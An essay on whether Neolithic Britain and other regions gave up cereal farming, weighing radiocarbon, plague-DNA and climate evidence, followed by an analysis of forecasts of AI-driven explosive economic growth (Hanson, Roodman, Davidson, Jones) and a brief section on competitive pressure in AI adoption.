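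Grain alone was not enough to produce a state. People in Southwest Asia grew cereals for more than 5,000 years before the first state formed, and the farmers who spread cereals across Europe lived in villages without kings for thousands of years. Even in southern Iraq, new states formed after the river shifted mainly where the population was already dense and the slope of the land forced communities to cooperate over water.

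The case that grain was necessary is much stronger, but only for large states that lived off their own farmland. Mayshar and colleagues say that every such state they know of relied on cereals, and they argue that three apparent exceptions in the *Ethnographic Atlas* are not real ones. Venice and the Nabateans, an ancient people of the Arabian desert, lived by taxing trade. The Incas grew maize but also freeze-dried potatoes in the mountains, which made a root crop almost as easy to store as grain. Some foragers in California dried and stored salmon, and they also developed permanent villages and marked differences in rank. It probably mattered most that a harvest came all at once and could be stored, and cereals were by far the most common crops with both traits.

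## Britain and other places that gave up cereal farming

Farmers took cereals with them as they spread across Europe, and in most places their descendants went on growing them. Britain is the best-documented exception. Immigrants from the continent brought wheat, barley and cattle to Britain around 4000 BCE. Within a few centuries people in most of Britain had largely stopped growing cereals, and they did not depend on them again until about 1500 BCE, though they kept cattle and pigs throughout. This looks like a way out of Harari's trap, in which giving up farming means starvation, but only if people gave up cereals by choice and did not die in large numbers as a result.

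### Counting dated grains

Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, collected more than 700 radiocarbon dates taken directly from charred cereals, hazelnut shells and other edible plants. Living things take in a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a grain gives a range for its age. One sample of emmer, an early wheat, from Woolwich in London dates to between 3940 and 3370 BCE, and another from the same site to between 3770 and 3630 BCE.

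To estimate change over time from such ranges, researchers spread each item over its possible years and add up the results. The first Woolwich sample is spread over 570 years and the second over 140, so the second adds roughly four times as much to each of its years. If more people leave more rubbish, the total should rise and fall with the population. Comparing the totals for grain and nutshell gives a rough idea of what people ate.

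Dating the grains themselves matters because later grains work their way down into older pits. In this collection, 19% of the crop remains dated from about 500 BCE or later. At Durrington Walls, a large settlement near Stonehenge, excavators sampled carefully and found cereals, but none of the grains they dated was Neolithic.

Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, updated the dates and separated the Scottish islands from the mainland:

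| Years BCE | Mainland Britain | Scottish islands |
|---|---|---|
| 3600–3350 | Cereals and population fall | Barley growing and population increase |
| 3350–2850 | Cereals become rare, hazelnuts continue | Barley growing continues |
| 2850–2450 | Almost no cereals | Population falls, and barley nearly disappears |
| 2450–2000 | Newcomers arrive, a little cereal growing returns, population recovers | Population recovers |
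| From 1500 | Cereals and population rise sharply | Booms and declines out of step with the mainland |

By about 2350 BCE, the total of radiocarbon dates on plants from the mainland had fallen to around a quarter of its earlier level. Dates on wild plants had fallen to 30% and dates on cereals to 13%, and over the next three centuries cereals declined to a trace. Hazelnuts made up a larger share of the plant food, but people were gathering fewer of them than before.

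### Objections and the state of the question

Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, objected that one model should not cover all of Britain and Ireland, because the importance of crops probably varied from place to place. She listed Scottish sites with Late Neolithic cereals. Stevens and Fuller checked 13 of the mainland sites and found only four that clearly had more than ten grains. The richest, Lairg, has 3,546 grains, but its date comes from wood charcoal that may not belong with the grain. The other three date to between 3400 and 2900 BCE. Barley from a site in East Lothian may be a few centuries younger. Bishop's evidence therefore makes the decline in mainland Scotland later and patchier, but very little grain dates from the centuries after 2900 BCE.

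Preservation is another difficulty. Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues (2020), in *The Earliest Farming in Britain*, point out that people threw nutshells on the fire as rubbish but rarely burned grain on purpose, and that shell survives charring at a wider range of temperatures than grain does. They think the first British farmers lived mainly on cereals from small, well-manured plots. But the preservation bias makes hazelnuts look too important in every period, so it can't by itself explain why grain finds became rarer after 3600 BCE. It could explain the decline only if people also started handling grain differently.

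Bishop replied again, asking in the article's title whether the dates measure farming or "the archaeology of us". Archaeologists choose what to date, and their choices can create a false collapse. Bevan, Colledge and colleagues (2017), in *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production*, summed over 30,000 dates of all kinds from Britain and Ireland. Their curve drops in Roman times, probably because archaeologists usually date Roman sites in England and Wales by coins and pottery. But it also drops during the Great Famine and the Black Death, when written records confirm a decline. In the Neolithic, it falls from about 3500 BCE in all four regions they compared. General neglect of the period by archaeologists would not easily explain why the shares of dated hazelnuts and cattle rise as the share of wheat falls.

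The size of the population loss is harder to establish. Herders who move around build fewer houses and dig fewer pits, so a switch to herding would lower the number of dates even if the population stayed the same. Pollen records show woodland growing back, which is independent evidence that people were clearing and tilling less land, but they don't show how many herders lived there.

de Vareilles, Woodbridge and colleagues (2023), in *The development of arable cultivation in the south-east of England*, treat the decline as established. In their account, people across most of Britain and Ireland greatly reduced cereal growing, and in some regions, including the south-east, they stopped altogether. How complete the change was elsewhere is still open. A doctoral project at the University of York set out to discover whether the reduction was widespread or local.

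### Booms and collapses across Europe

Like Britain, other parts of Europe lost people after farming arrived. In 2013 Stephen Shennan and colleagues summed radiocarbon dates region by region and found that early farming populations in central and northwest Europe had repeatedly boomed and collapsed. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes how populations in most regions declined within a few hundred years of the first farmers' arrival, then went through further booms and declines while trending upward.

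A curve of summed radiocarbon dates rises and falls even if the population grows smoothly, because the samples are small and radiocarbon dates convert unevenly to calendar years. Researchers therefore simulate many sets of dates from a smoothly growing population and treat a dip as evidence of decline only if it falls outside the range of nearly all the simulations. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares the radiocarbon curve with Bocquet-Appel's measure from cemeteries, the share of young people among the dead. Both show the boom, but only the radiocarbon curve shows a statistically significant collapse.

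A fall in population to a quarter of its earlier level, as in Britain, need not have been catastrophic in any single lifetime. If it took three centuries, each generation was about 11% smaller than the last, so couples raised an average of 1.78 children to adulthood instead of 2. Emigration could account for some of the decline. If the fall lasted until 2350 BCE, the average was about 1.95, too small a change for anyone to notice.

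In the Malthusian example, the village that went back to foraging also shrank to a quarter of its size, but it would have shrunk just as much if bad weather had halved its harvests. A fall in population therefore doesn't help us tell whether the British were forced to give up cereal farming or chose to.

Shennan and colleagues suspected that farming itself caused the population decline, perhaps because a growing population wore out its soils or relied on too few crops and animals. Colledge, Conolly and colleagues (2019), in *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis*, found that cereal production fell during the decline as farmers shifted to less fertile soils. However, long-running experiments show that continuous cultivation need not exhaust the soil. At Rothamsted in England, barley grew on the same two plots every year for 110 years, and the unmanured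 plot still produced a quarter to a half as much as the manured one. Signs of severe erosion in Britain also mostly date from the Bronze Age onwards, after the decline.

The alternative explanation is climate. Stevens and Fuller link the British decline to colder, wetter weather, which can ruin wheat in the field or in storage. Lake sediments in western Ireland record an especially cool, wet spell from 3360 to 3290 BCE, during which people left the area and the forest returned. Wheat disappears from the dated Scottish remains after about 3400 BCE while hardier barley continues, as we would expect if cold or rain was to blame. But there are many climate records, and they sometimes disagree even at the same site, so a researcher who looks for a bad spell near a given date has a good chance of finding one.

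Timing could help separate the two explanations. Collapses caused by a worsening climate should fall at about the same date in different regions, while collapses caused by farming undermining itself should come at about the same interval after farming arrived. In Italy the long decline began around 5500 BCE, whereas *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)* dates a decline in central Germany to between 3050 and 2950 BCE. These differences count against a single period of bad climate across the continent, although the same weather can hurt one region and help another. The four British and Irish regions declined together, but farming had also reached them at about the same time, so they fit both explanations. Bevan and colleagues favour climate but accept that overpopulation may have made the declines worse.

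Conflict could also have reduced the population a few centuries after farmers arrived. The massacres at Talheim and other sites in central Europe fit that timing. Fear of raids can empty a district without many deaths if families abandon the land between hostile groups. Conflict would not explain why people in Britain gave up wheat before barley.

### Plague in farmers' tombs and foragers' graves

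Geneticists have recently found another possible cause, plague. In *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024) examined DNA from 108 people, most of them buried in stone tombs in western Sweden. At least 17% carried *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. They traced one family through six generations and found that the disease spread through the community three separate times within about 120 years.

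The true proportion was probably higher, because tests on old bones miss many infections. Researchers who tested known plague victims from medieval London detected the bacterium in only about a fifth of the samples. But the people in a tomb are not a random sample of the living, and a high proportion of plague among the dead does not show what proportion of the population died. Early strains also lacked the gene that lets the bacterium survive in fleas, so some researchers thought these strains caused only a stomach illness.

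That objection is now weaker. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) reports plague in 18 of 46 people from four cemeteries in southeast Siberia. Among the relatives identified at the largest cemetery, fathers were decades older at death than their children, and siblings' ages at death differed by no more than nine years, which fits a family dying at roughly the same time. Unusually many of the dead were children, and many graves held more than one body.

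These people were mobile foragers who lived far from any farmers. Their deaths make it more plausible that the early plague also killed Swedish farmers, but they weaken the claim that plague needed dense farming villages. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* reports 42 probable plague cases, about 3% of the samples, with the earliest between western Russia and Lake Baikal.

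Plague is a poor explanation for the start of the British decline. The Swedish farmers lived between about 3250 and 2950 BCE, and British cereals had begun to disappear about three centuries earlier. Plague could still have slowed a recovery, and other infections may also have contributed. In *Identification of microbial pathogens in Neolithic Scandinavian humans*, Bergfeldt, Kırdök and colleagues (2024) report finding *Salmonella* in two later farmers who shared a grave, and suggest that it killed them.

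### The Pitted Ware foragers

From about 3450 to 2450 BCE, people of the Pitted Ware culture hunted seals and fished along the coasts of southern Scandinavia. Their culture appeared centuries after the first farmers, but their DNA suggests that they were not farmers who had returned to foraging. They shared much of their ancestry with the foragers who had lived in Europe before farming, whereas former farmers should have had mostly Anatolian ancestry.

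Some Pitted Ware foragers had children with farmers. Seersholm and colleagues identified a woman in a Swedish farmers' tomb who was probably the daughter of a farmer and a Pitted Ware forager. Another woman had about one-third forager ancestry. Both lived near the end of the local farming culture, when the farming population may have been in crisis.

On Gotland, the foragers' culture outlasted the farmers'. Together with the DNA, this suggests that a region can return to foraging without any farmers becoming foragers, if foragers outlast the farmers or take over their land. The Pitted Ware culture is therefore better evidence that foraging could compete with farming on a coast rich in food than that farmers wanted to return to it.

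The Mlabri of northern Thailand, who lived by foraging until recently, are a more likely case of a real return from farming to foraging. In 2005 Hiroki Oota and colleagues found no variation in the stretch of maternal DNA they compared, and concluded that a tiny group had founded the Mlabri within roughly the last thousand years. Since the Mlabri language is related to those of neighbouring farmers, the founders probably came from a farming village. Apparently a few families could leave farming and survive for centuries while most people in the region kept growing rice.

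### Graeber and Wengrow on refusing to farm

Graeber and Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* that cases like these undermine the idea of an agricultural revolution. They say that people knew about cultivation for thousands of years and farmed as much as suited them, sometimes as a sideline and sometimes not at all. They also argue that many peoples changed their political arrangements with the season, so they knew that hierarchy was optional. They think the important question is how societies lost the freedom to experiment.

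The claim about part-time cultivation is the best supported. The people of the Rhine and Meuse wetlands and the herders of the eastern Maghreb combined some farming with wild food, and the slow domestication of cereals in the Fertile Crescent is further evidence for it. But this mix was less common than Graeber and Wengrow's account might suggest. In Bowles and Choi's ethnographic records, societies that got nearly all or almost none of their food from farming outnumbered those in between by more than two to one.

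Graeber and Wengrow's most striking example of people rejecting cereal farming is Stonehenge. They write that its builders' ancestors had grown cereals, but gave them up around 3300 BCE and went back to hazelnuts as their staple plant food, while keeping their pigs and cattle. The evidence supports the loss of cereals in southern England. It is weaker for hazelnuts as a staple, because their shells survive burning so well that hazelnuts look more important than they were. The number of dated nutshells also fell, and much of the diet was probably meat and milk.

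The best argument that people chose to stay away from cereals is that they did not return to them when the climate improved. Warmer weather returned around 3200 BCE, and farmers on the Scottish islands still had barley they could have traded as seed, yet grain remained scarce across much of Britain for some 800 years. Stevens and Fuller accept that custom may have kept people from growing cereals again. They also regard the response to a bad climate as partly cultural, since the islanders relied more on barley when the mainlanders relied less on it.

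A simpler explanation, though, is economic. Once the population had fallen, each family had more pasture and woodland, and growing and grinding cereals may not have been worth the effort. People would still have chosen to give up cereals, but for reasons of work and food. The grain and nutshells don't show that they associated cereals with rulers and rejected both. They also built some of the largest monuments in Europe, so they were hardly opposed to organised labour.

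The evidence for seasonal politics comes mostly from recent peoples. The Nambikwara of Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss visited in the 1930s, gardened in villages during the rainy season and foraged in small bands for the rest of the year. Their chiefs gave orders while travelling and relied on persuasion in the village. This is good evidence that people can live under two kinds of authority in one year, but it does not show whether Neolithic people did. The Nambikwara had also lost many people to epidemics shortly before Lévi-Strauss's visit.

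### Household, region and species

A household could give up farming only if it had wild food within reach and the skill to get it. Agta families can move between camps that farm more and camps that farm less, and some people who fled early states may have gone back to foraging. Giving up farming becomes harder as neighbours clear the forest. Hunting also takes years to learn, so a family whose grandparents had stopped hunting could not easily return to it.

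A region could also give up cereals, as Britain did, but probably only if its population fell. The fall may have come from famine, emigration or a long run of slightly smaller families, and the dates aren't enough to tell which. About 70 generations lived in Britain between 3300 and 1500 BCE, and most of them herded animals and ate little bread.

People of mainly continental ancestry arrived in Britain around 2400 BCE and largely replaced the earlier population, but they too were mostly herders. Cereals became important again only around 1600 BCE, during further migrations. Because the population changed centuries before the diet did, Britain is not a simple case of cereal farmers displacing people who had refused to grow cereals.

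Local reversals can go on indefinitely without stopping the worldwide spread of farming. As an invented example, suppose that every thousand years a tenth of farming regions return to foraging, while half of foraging regions take up farming or lose their land to farmers. The world settles at five farming regions for every foraging one, with one in twelve of all regions returning to foraging each millennium. If farmers live 20 times as densely as foragers, the foraging regions hold about 1% of all people. Graeber and Wengrow could therefore be right about the variety of human societies even though nearly everyone ended up in farming ones.

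Giving up farming would have been much harder for humanity as a whole than for these places. If every five foragers need 60 square kilometres, the figure that Bowles and Choi use, the world's ice-free land could feed about 11 million foragers, or one for every 750 people alive today. Rich coasts and river valleys would support higher densities, but the world's population had probably already passed 11 million by 3000 BCE. Even if everyone could have lived by foraging then, every region would have had to stop farming, because farmers from any region that carried on could have moved into land that the others had stopped farming.

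## The farming revolution in forecasts of AI-driven growth

Farming features in forecasts about AI because of the same population growth that ruled out a general return to foraging. World output grew far faster after farming than before it, and far faster again after industrialization. Some forecasters treat the two revolutions as examples of one rare kind of event and ask whether AI could cause a third. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropic fund, defined "transformative" AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, think it unclear what "comparable" means. They suggest calling a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, so that no motivated group could undo it.

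In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky later described two ways to read the record. Growth may have sped up continuously, in which case farming was a minor fluctuation in a long trend. Alternatively, a new and faster kind of growth may have begun, which would make farming one of only two precedents for what AI might do.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson is the main advocate of the view that growth speeds up in jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from DeLong, who had inferred ancient output from population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. For the oldest dates, Hanson used genetic evidence, which suggests that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago.

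A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

output = (*x*^*p* + *y*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

If the power *p* is 1, the two simply add up. If *p* is large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden. If *p* is a small positive number, the modes complement each other and the switch is slow. The best fit had three modes:

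| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Date it became the larger part | Doublings of output so far | Power *p* at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | 2020 CE | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming began thousands of years before 4856 BCE. If it doubled every 909 years until it matched foraging on that date, it would have been about a fortieth the size of foraging in 9700 BCE. The high power, which represents an abrupt transition, fits what happened in most of Europe, where farmers competed with foragers for the same land and replaced them. The shift to industry was gradual because industry supplied farms with machines, while better farming freed workers for factories.

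The curve eventually settles at a doubling time of 6.3 years, but world output has actually been doubling about every 15 years. In later summaries, Hanson uses rounder doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry.

Hanson gave the popular version of his forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Farming sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, so another jump of the same kind would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. That is a wide range, from about 100,000-fold growth in a year to 16-fold. The article instead forecasts "a week to a month", which does not follow from 15 years. That is close to the roughly 1.3 to 5.5 weeks that the 6.3-year figure gives, so Hanson may have carried it over from the earlier paper.

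The date of the next jump is much less certain than its size. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as animal brains went through before humans appeared, it will end in about 2072. When Hanson tested his method on the data up to 1900, it gave nearly the right doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the switch in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

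Hanson's forecast of the growth rate also changed as he worked. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message to a mailing list, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 his estimate was one to two weeks. Hanson (2000) wrote in the December version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The caution is warranted, because a forecast that changes this much with small changes in data and method can't be precise.

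### What Hanson claims about AI

Hanson's argument that machines would cause the next jump is separate from the growth curves, which do not concern AI. He argues that no improvement confined to a small sector could cause it. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a few percent of a rich economy, whereas about two thirds of income goes directly to wages. Only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour would affect the whole economy at once.

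In IEEE Spectrum he pictures jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. So far machines have taken over jobs gradually, and the remaining jobs have mostly become more valuable. Car factories, for example, ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of designers. If many jobs lie on a plateau, meaning they are about equally hard to automate, a small further improvement in machines would let them take over all of those jobs. Growth would then speed up because people can make machine workers much faster than they can raise and train children, and because computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows.

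Hanson's forecast requires only machines that do most mental work about as well as people, not a machine that redesigns itself into a superintelligence within a week, which he considers unlikely any time soon. He guesses that the machines doing this work will be computer copies of scanned human brains rather than programs designed from scratch. That guess looks much weaker now that AI systems trained on data do so much mental work without copying anyone's brain, but the growth argument does not depend on it.

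Hanson also does not expect the change soon. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker says Hanson likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated, which would put full automation centuries away. The speaker disagrees with that method. Expecting the transition to be far off is consistent with expecting it to be very fast.

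### Growth that rises with size

On the smooth view, growth speeds up because more people have more ideas. Any number of people can use the idea for a better plough or a new seed, so a larger population improves its techniques faster. The economist Michael Kremer made this argument in 1993, using population estimates that went back a million years.

In the earlier Malthusian example, a 1% improvement in technique eventually raises population by about 2%. If the growth rate of technique is proportional to the number of people, then the population growth rate is too, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

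A more general equation covers both this case and ordinary exponential growth. If Y is output,

growth rate of Y = *s* × Y^B

When B is 0, the growth rate is constant. In Kremer's case, B is 1. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, added random shocks to the model, fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE, and estimated B at about 0.55.

With any B above zero, the modeled economy becomes infinite in finite time. With B = 1, each doubling of the economy doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and infinitely many doublings fit within 2,000 years. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, and all of them together take about 3.2 times as long as the first.

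The algebra gives a date. Since Y rises by *s* × Y^(1+B) a year, the quantity Y^(−B) falls by a constant amount, B × *s*, every year. Y becomes infinite when that quantity reaches zero, and the time left is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, with B = 0.55, the formula gives infinite output about 50 years after 2019. Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. By the formula, reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, so the economy was growing at little more than half the rate the long-run curve requires.

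In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and found that it became infinite in 2026. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November, evidently as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer added as many people to come up with new ideas.

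Roodman's main argument for taking the curve seriously is that it follows from standard economics once technology depends on investment. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produce one unit of output, and invest enough in a generation to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. If investment also quadruples, each stock grows by 4 units in the next generation, tripling from 2 to 6, and output rises nine-fold to 36. A generation later each stock is 42 and output is 1,764. If technology instead grew at a fixed rate whatever people spent on it, as in the older models of the economist Robert Solow, growth could settle at a steady rate.

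The curve fits history well but not perfectly. When Roodman fitted it only to data before each date and simulated what came next, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break rather than chance, which supports Hanson's view. Growth since 1990 has been lower than in most of the simulations.

*Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of output, based on DeLong's estimates, that show a similar pattern. Starting from year 0, output took 1,000 years to double, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On average, each doubling took 45% less time than the last, between the 32% that Roodman's exponent implies and the 50% that Kremer's implies. The acceleration then ended. The doubling that finished in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took longer.

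Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a surge. He does not expect output to become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and real growth comes in finite steps. When he added natural resources to the model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed.

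### How good the ancient data are

Both views depend on estimates of how many people were alive thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological datasets and found very little support for the claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy. He thinks the evidence fits a single jump in the growth rate, around the Industrial Revolution, at least as well.

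An error in a single population estimate can create or remove the acceleration. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 200 million in year 1, and that population then quadrupled by 1570, in line with the doublings above. Growth was 0.04% a year before year 1 and 0.09% after it, so the growth rate seems to have more than doubled. If there were really 400 million people in year 1, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods and the acceleration disappears. Historians can't rule out a twofold error.

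The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this point in a reply to Garfinkel but defended the smooth view. He argued that three separate modes need more adjustable numbers than one curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Growth has clearly sped up since 1500, when the data are best, and he thinks separate modes fit that period badly. He also distrusts counts of radiocarbon dates as a measure of population when people are changing how they live, as they were in Neolithic Britain.

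Roodman, also replying to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to infinity. He also pointed out that separate jumps offer little reassurance. If the economy doubles in weeks during the next growth mode, and that mode lasts for about ten doublings, it would end within about a year, and in the mode after that the economy could double in minutes or hours.

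Zahid and colleagues (2016) estimated from radiocarbon dates that populations grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the time since the Ice Age, and that forager populations grew at the same rate as those taking up farming. That rate is about 130 times Hanson's rate for foragers. If it is right, forager populations also went through much of the speedup that Hanson credits to farming, perhaps because the climate improved. Farming would then be a poor precedent for a technology that speeds up growth by itself.

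Farmer and forager populations can't have grown at the same rate everywhere indefinitely, because farmers ended up living far more densely. To become 20 times as dense as foragers over 5,000 years, farmers needed to outgrow them by about 0.06 percentage points a year. But the finding makes it doubtful that the growth rate jumped 250-fold when people began to farm. Hanson himself calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias.

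Even perfect data would give us only two jumps to learn from. If the logarithms of the two speed-ups (250-fold and 60-fold) are random draws from the same bell curve, the standard formula for predicting a third draw gives a 90% range from a twentyfold slowdown to a 300,000-fold speed-up. The next doubling time would then be between 300 years and half an hour. The historical pattern is a reason not to dismiss a third jump, but it gives almost no information about how large one would be.

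### Models of AI-driven growth

Newer forecasts rely less on ancient population and more on what AI might do to a modern economy. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connected the two. In the Malthusian past, more output meant more people, who produced more ideas and more output. If machines can do the work of people, output can instead pay for more machines, which produce more output. Davidson called growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years, about seven times as fast as it has recently. That speedup is much smaller than either of Hanson's past jumps.

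Critics say that such results are built into the equations. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the result depends on whether doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If it more than doubles output, growth rises to infinity, and if it falls even slightly short, growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace.

The criticism is fair about the very long run but weaker about the next few decades. If output is proportional to machines raised to the power 0.9, and people invest a fixed share of it, the growth rate of the stock of machines falls by only about 7% each time the stock doubles. The stock would therefore grow about a thousandfold before its growth rate halved.

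By 2026, economists had also modelled what happens when AI does AI research. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews this work and says that Davidson's 2026 model isolates the demanding conditions under which automated research leads to explosive growth. A simplified example shows why they are demanding. If each doubling of software quality makes the next doubling 1.6 times as hard to achieve, but also lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, research effort grows faster than the difficulty and progress speeds up. But if research also needs experiments on a fixed stock of chips, twice as many researchers might achieve only 1.4 times as much. The difficulty then grows faster than the effort, and progress slows down.

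Incentives could also limit growth. A speaker in *Economics of AI*, a conversation published by the research group Epoch AI, points out that companies pay for innovation because they expect to profit from it before a rival overtakes them. If new ideas come too fast, companies don't have time to recover the cost. He sees a hint of this among language models, where a competitor quickly beats each expensive new model. Yet companies have kept spending, which suggests this limit is still some way off. Epoch's own growth model can produce growth of around 30% a year, according to *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a 2025 commentary.

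### Bottlenecks

The main argument for modest growth is that production is limited by its weakest links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by the economist Charles Jones. Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers did not change that rate. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19%.

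Hanson's formula gives the same figure when its power, *p*, is negative. Output then follows the slower part of the economy, whereas with a positive *p* it follows the faster part. If a share *S* of inputs becomes free and unlimited and the rest stays the same, a negative *p* means that output is multiplied by (1 − *S*)^(1/*p*).

| Share of inputs that becomes unlimited | Output if *p* = −4 | Output if *p* = −1 |
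|---|---|---|
| 2% | up 0.5% | up 2% |
| 50% | up 19% | 2 times |
| 90% | up 78% | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

With *p* at −4, even automating nine tenths of the economy does not double output. The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for an economy like this, and the two columns differ 30-fold by the fourth row. Neither column has a limit in the last row, so the argument is about whether people will always have some essential task that machines can't do, or whether land, energy and minerals will become the limiting factor.

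Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to this question. He discusses a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within decades or even years. A 4% gain by 2040 adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. If Jones's 19% arrived over two decades, it would add about 0.9 points a year to the usual 2%, which is large by the standards of growth economics but very small by Hanson's.

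In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also says that most innovations, including writing and computers, did not change the growth rate, and that only a few exceedingly rare ones did. Both he and Jones would expect a century and a half of 2% growth within the industrial era, so we can't use the steady growth since 1870 to determine whether AI will leave the growth rate unchanged, as electricity did, or raise it, as farming did.

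Farming could replace foraging because a family could live almost entirely on crops and animals. To repeat that jump, AI would have to replace the old economy just as fully, with machines mining the metals, building the power stations and making the chips as well as writing the software. If AI did only cognitive work, the rest of the economy would still be large and would be the bottleneck. I think the bottleneck models are the better guide while people still do most physical work, but become unreliable if robots take it over, because the share in the table then approaches 100%.

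### Output and income per head

All these forecasts measure output, and for the distant past output is little more than a count of people. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 each, the estimated cost of bare subsistence, and Hanson measures world output as the number of people it could keep at subsistence. The speed-up that both attribute to the farming era is therefore faster population growth, with no rise in income per head. These measures leave out farmers' shorter stature and lost leisure.

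The Malthusian mechanism is unlikely to apply to people in the same way after an AI boom. If output doubled every three months, the human population could not keep up, so output per person would rise rapidly. But Hanson expects the mechanism to apply to the machines. In his later writing about an economy of copied minds, the minds or their owners keep making copies until a copy earns barely enough to pay for its hardware and energy. Output doubles every month or so, and most workers live near subsistence.

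People with no property could also lose. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, with 67 going to wages and 33 to the owners of land and businesses. Output then rises 16-fold, to 1,600, and machines do nearly everything, so wages fall to 1% of the total. Wages are now 16 units, less than a quarter of what they were, although average income is 16 times as high. Hanson thinks a small part of the new wealth would be enough for people to live comfortably. But everyone would have to own some of it or receive a share from those who do, and a growth model can't show whether they will.

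Ruan points out that output can rise while health, trust and people's control over their lives decline. Welfare can also improve in ways that mostly don't appear in output figures. Jones suggests that AI-based medical research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. That could matter more to them than a 19% rise in output.

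## Competition and choice in AI development

Whether people share in the wealth that AI produces depends partly on whether anyone can control how it spreads. A company may adopt AI because it is useful, or because it expects to lose customers to rivals that adopt it. The purchase alone doesn't show which reason was stronger, but the reason matters for the comparison with farming. Where farmers displaced foragers in Europe, it made little difference whether the foragers liked farming. If AI spreads through similar competition, it could take over most work and most decisions even if few people want that.

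### Dafoe on technology and rivals

The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives history, and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he cited an old saying that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." People can ignore a new technology while their rivals do, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

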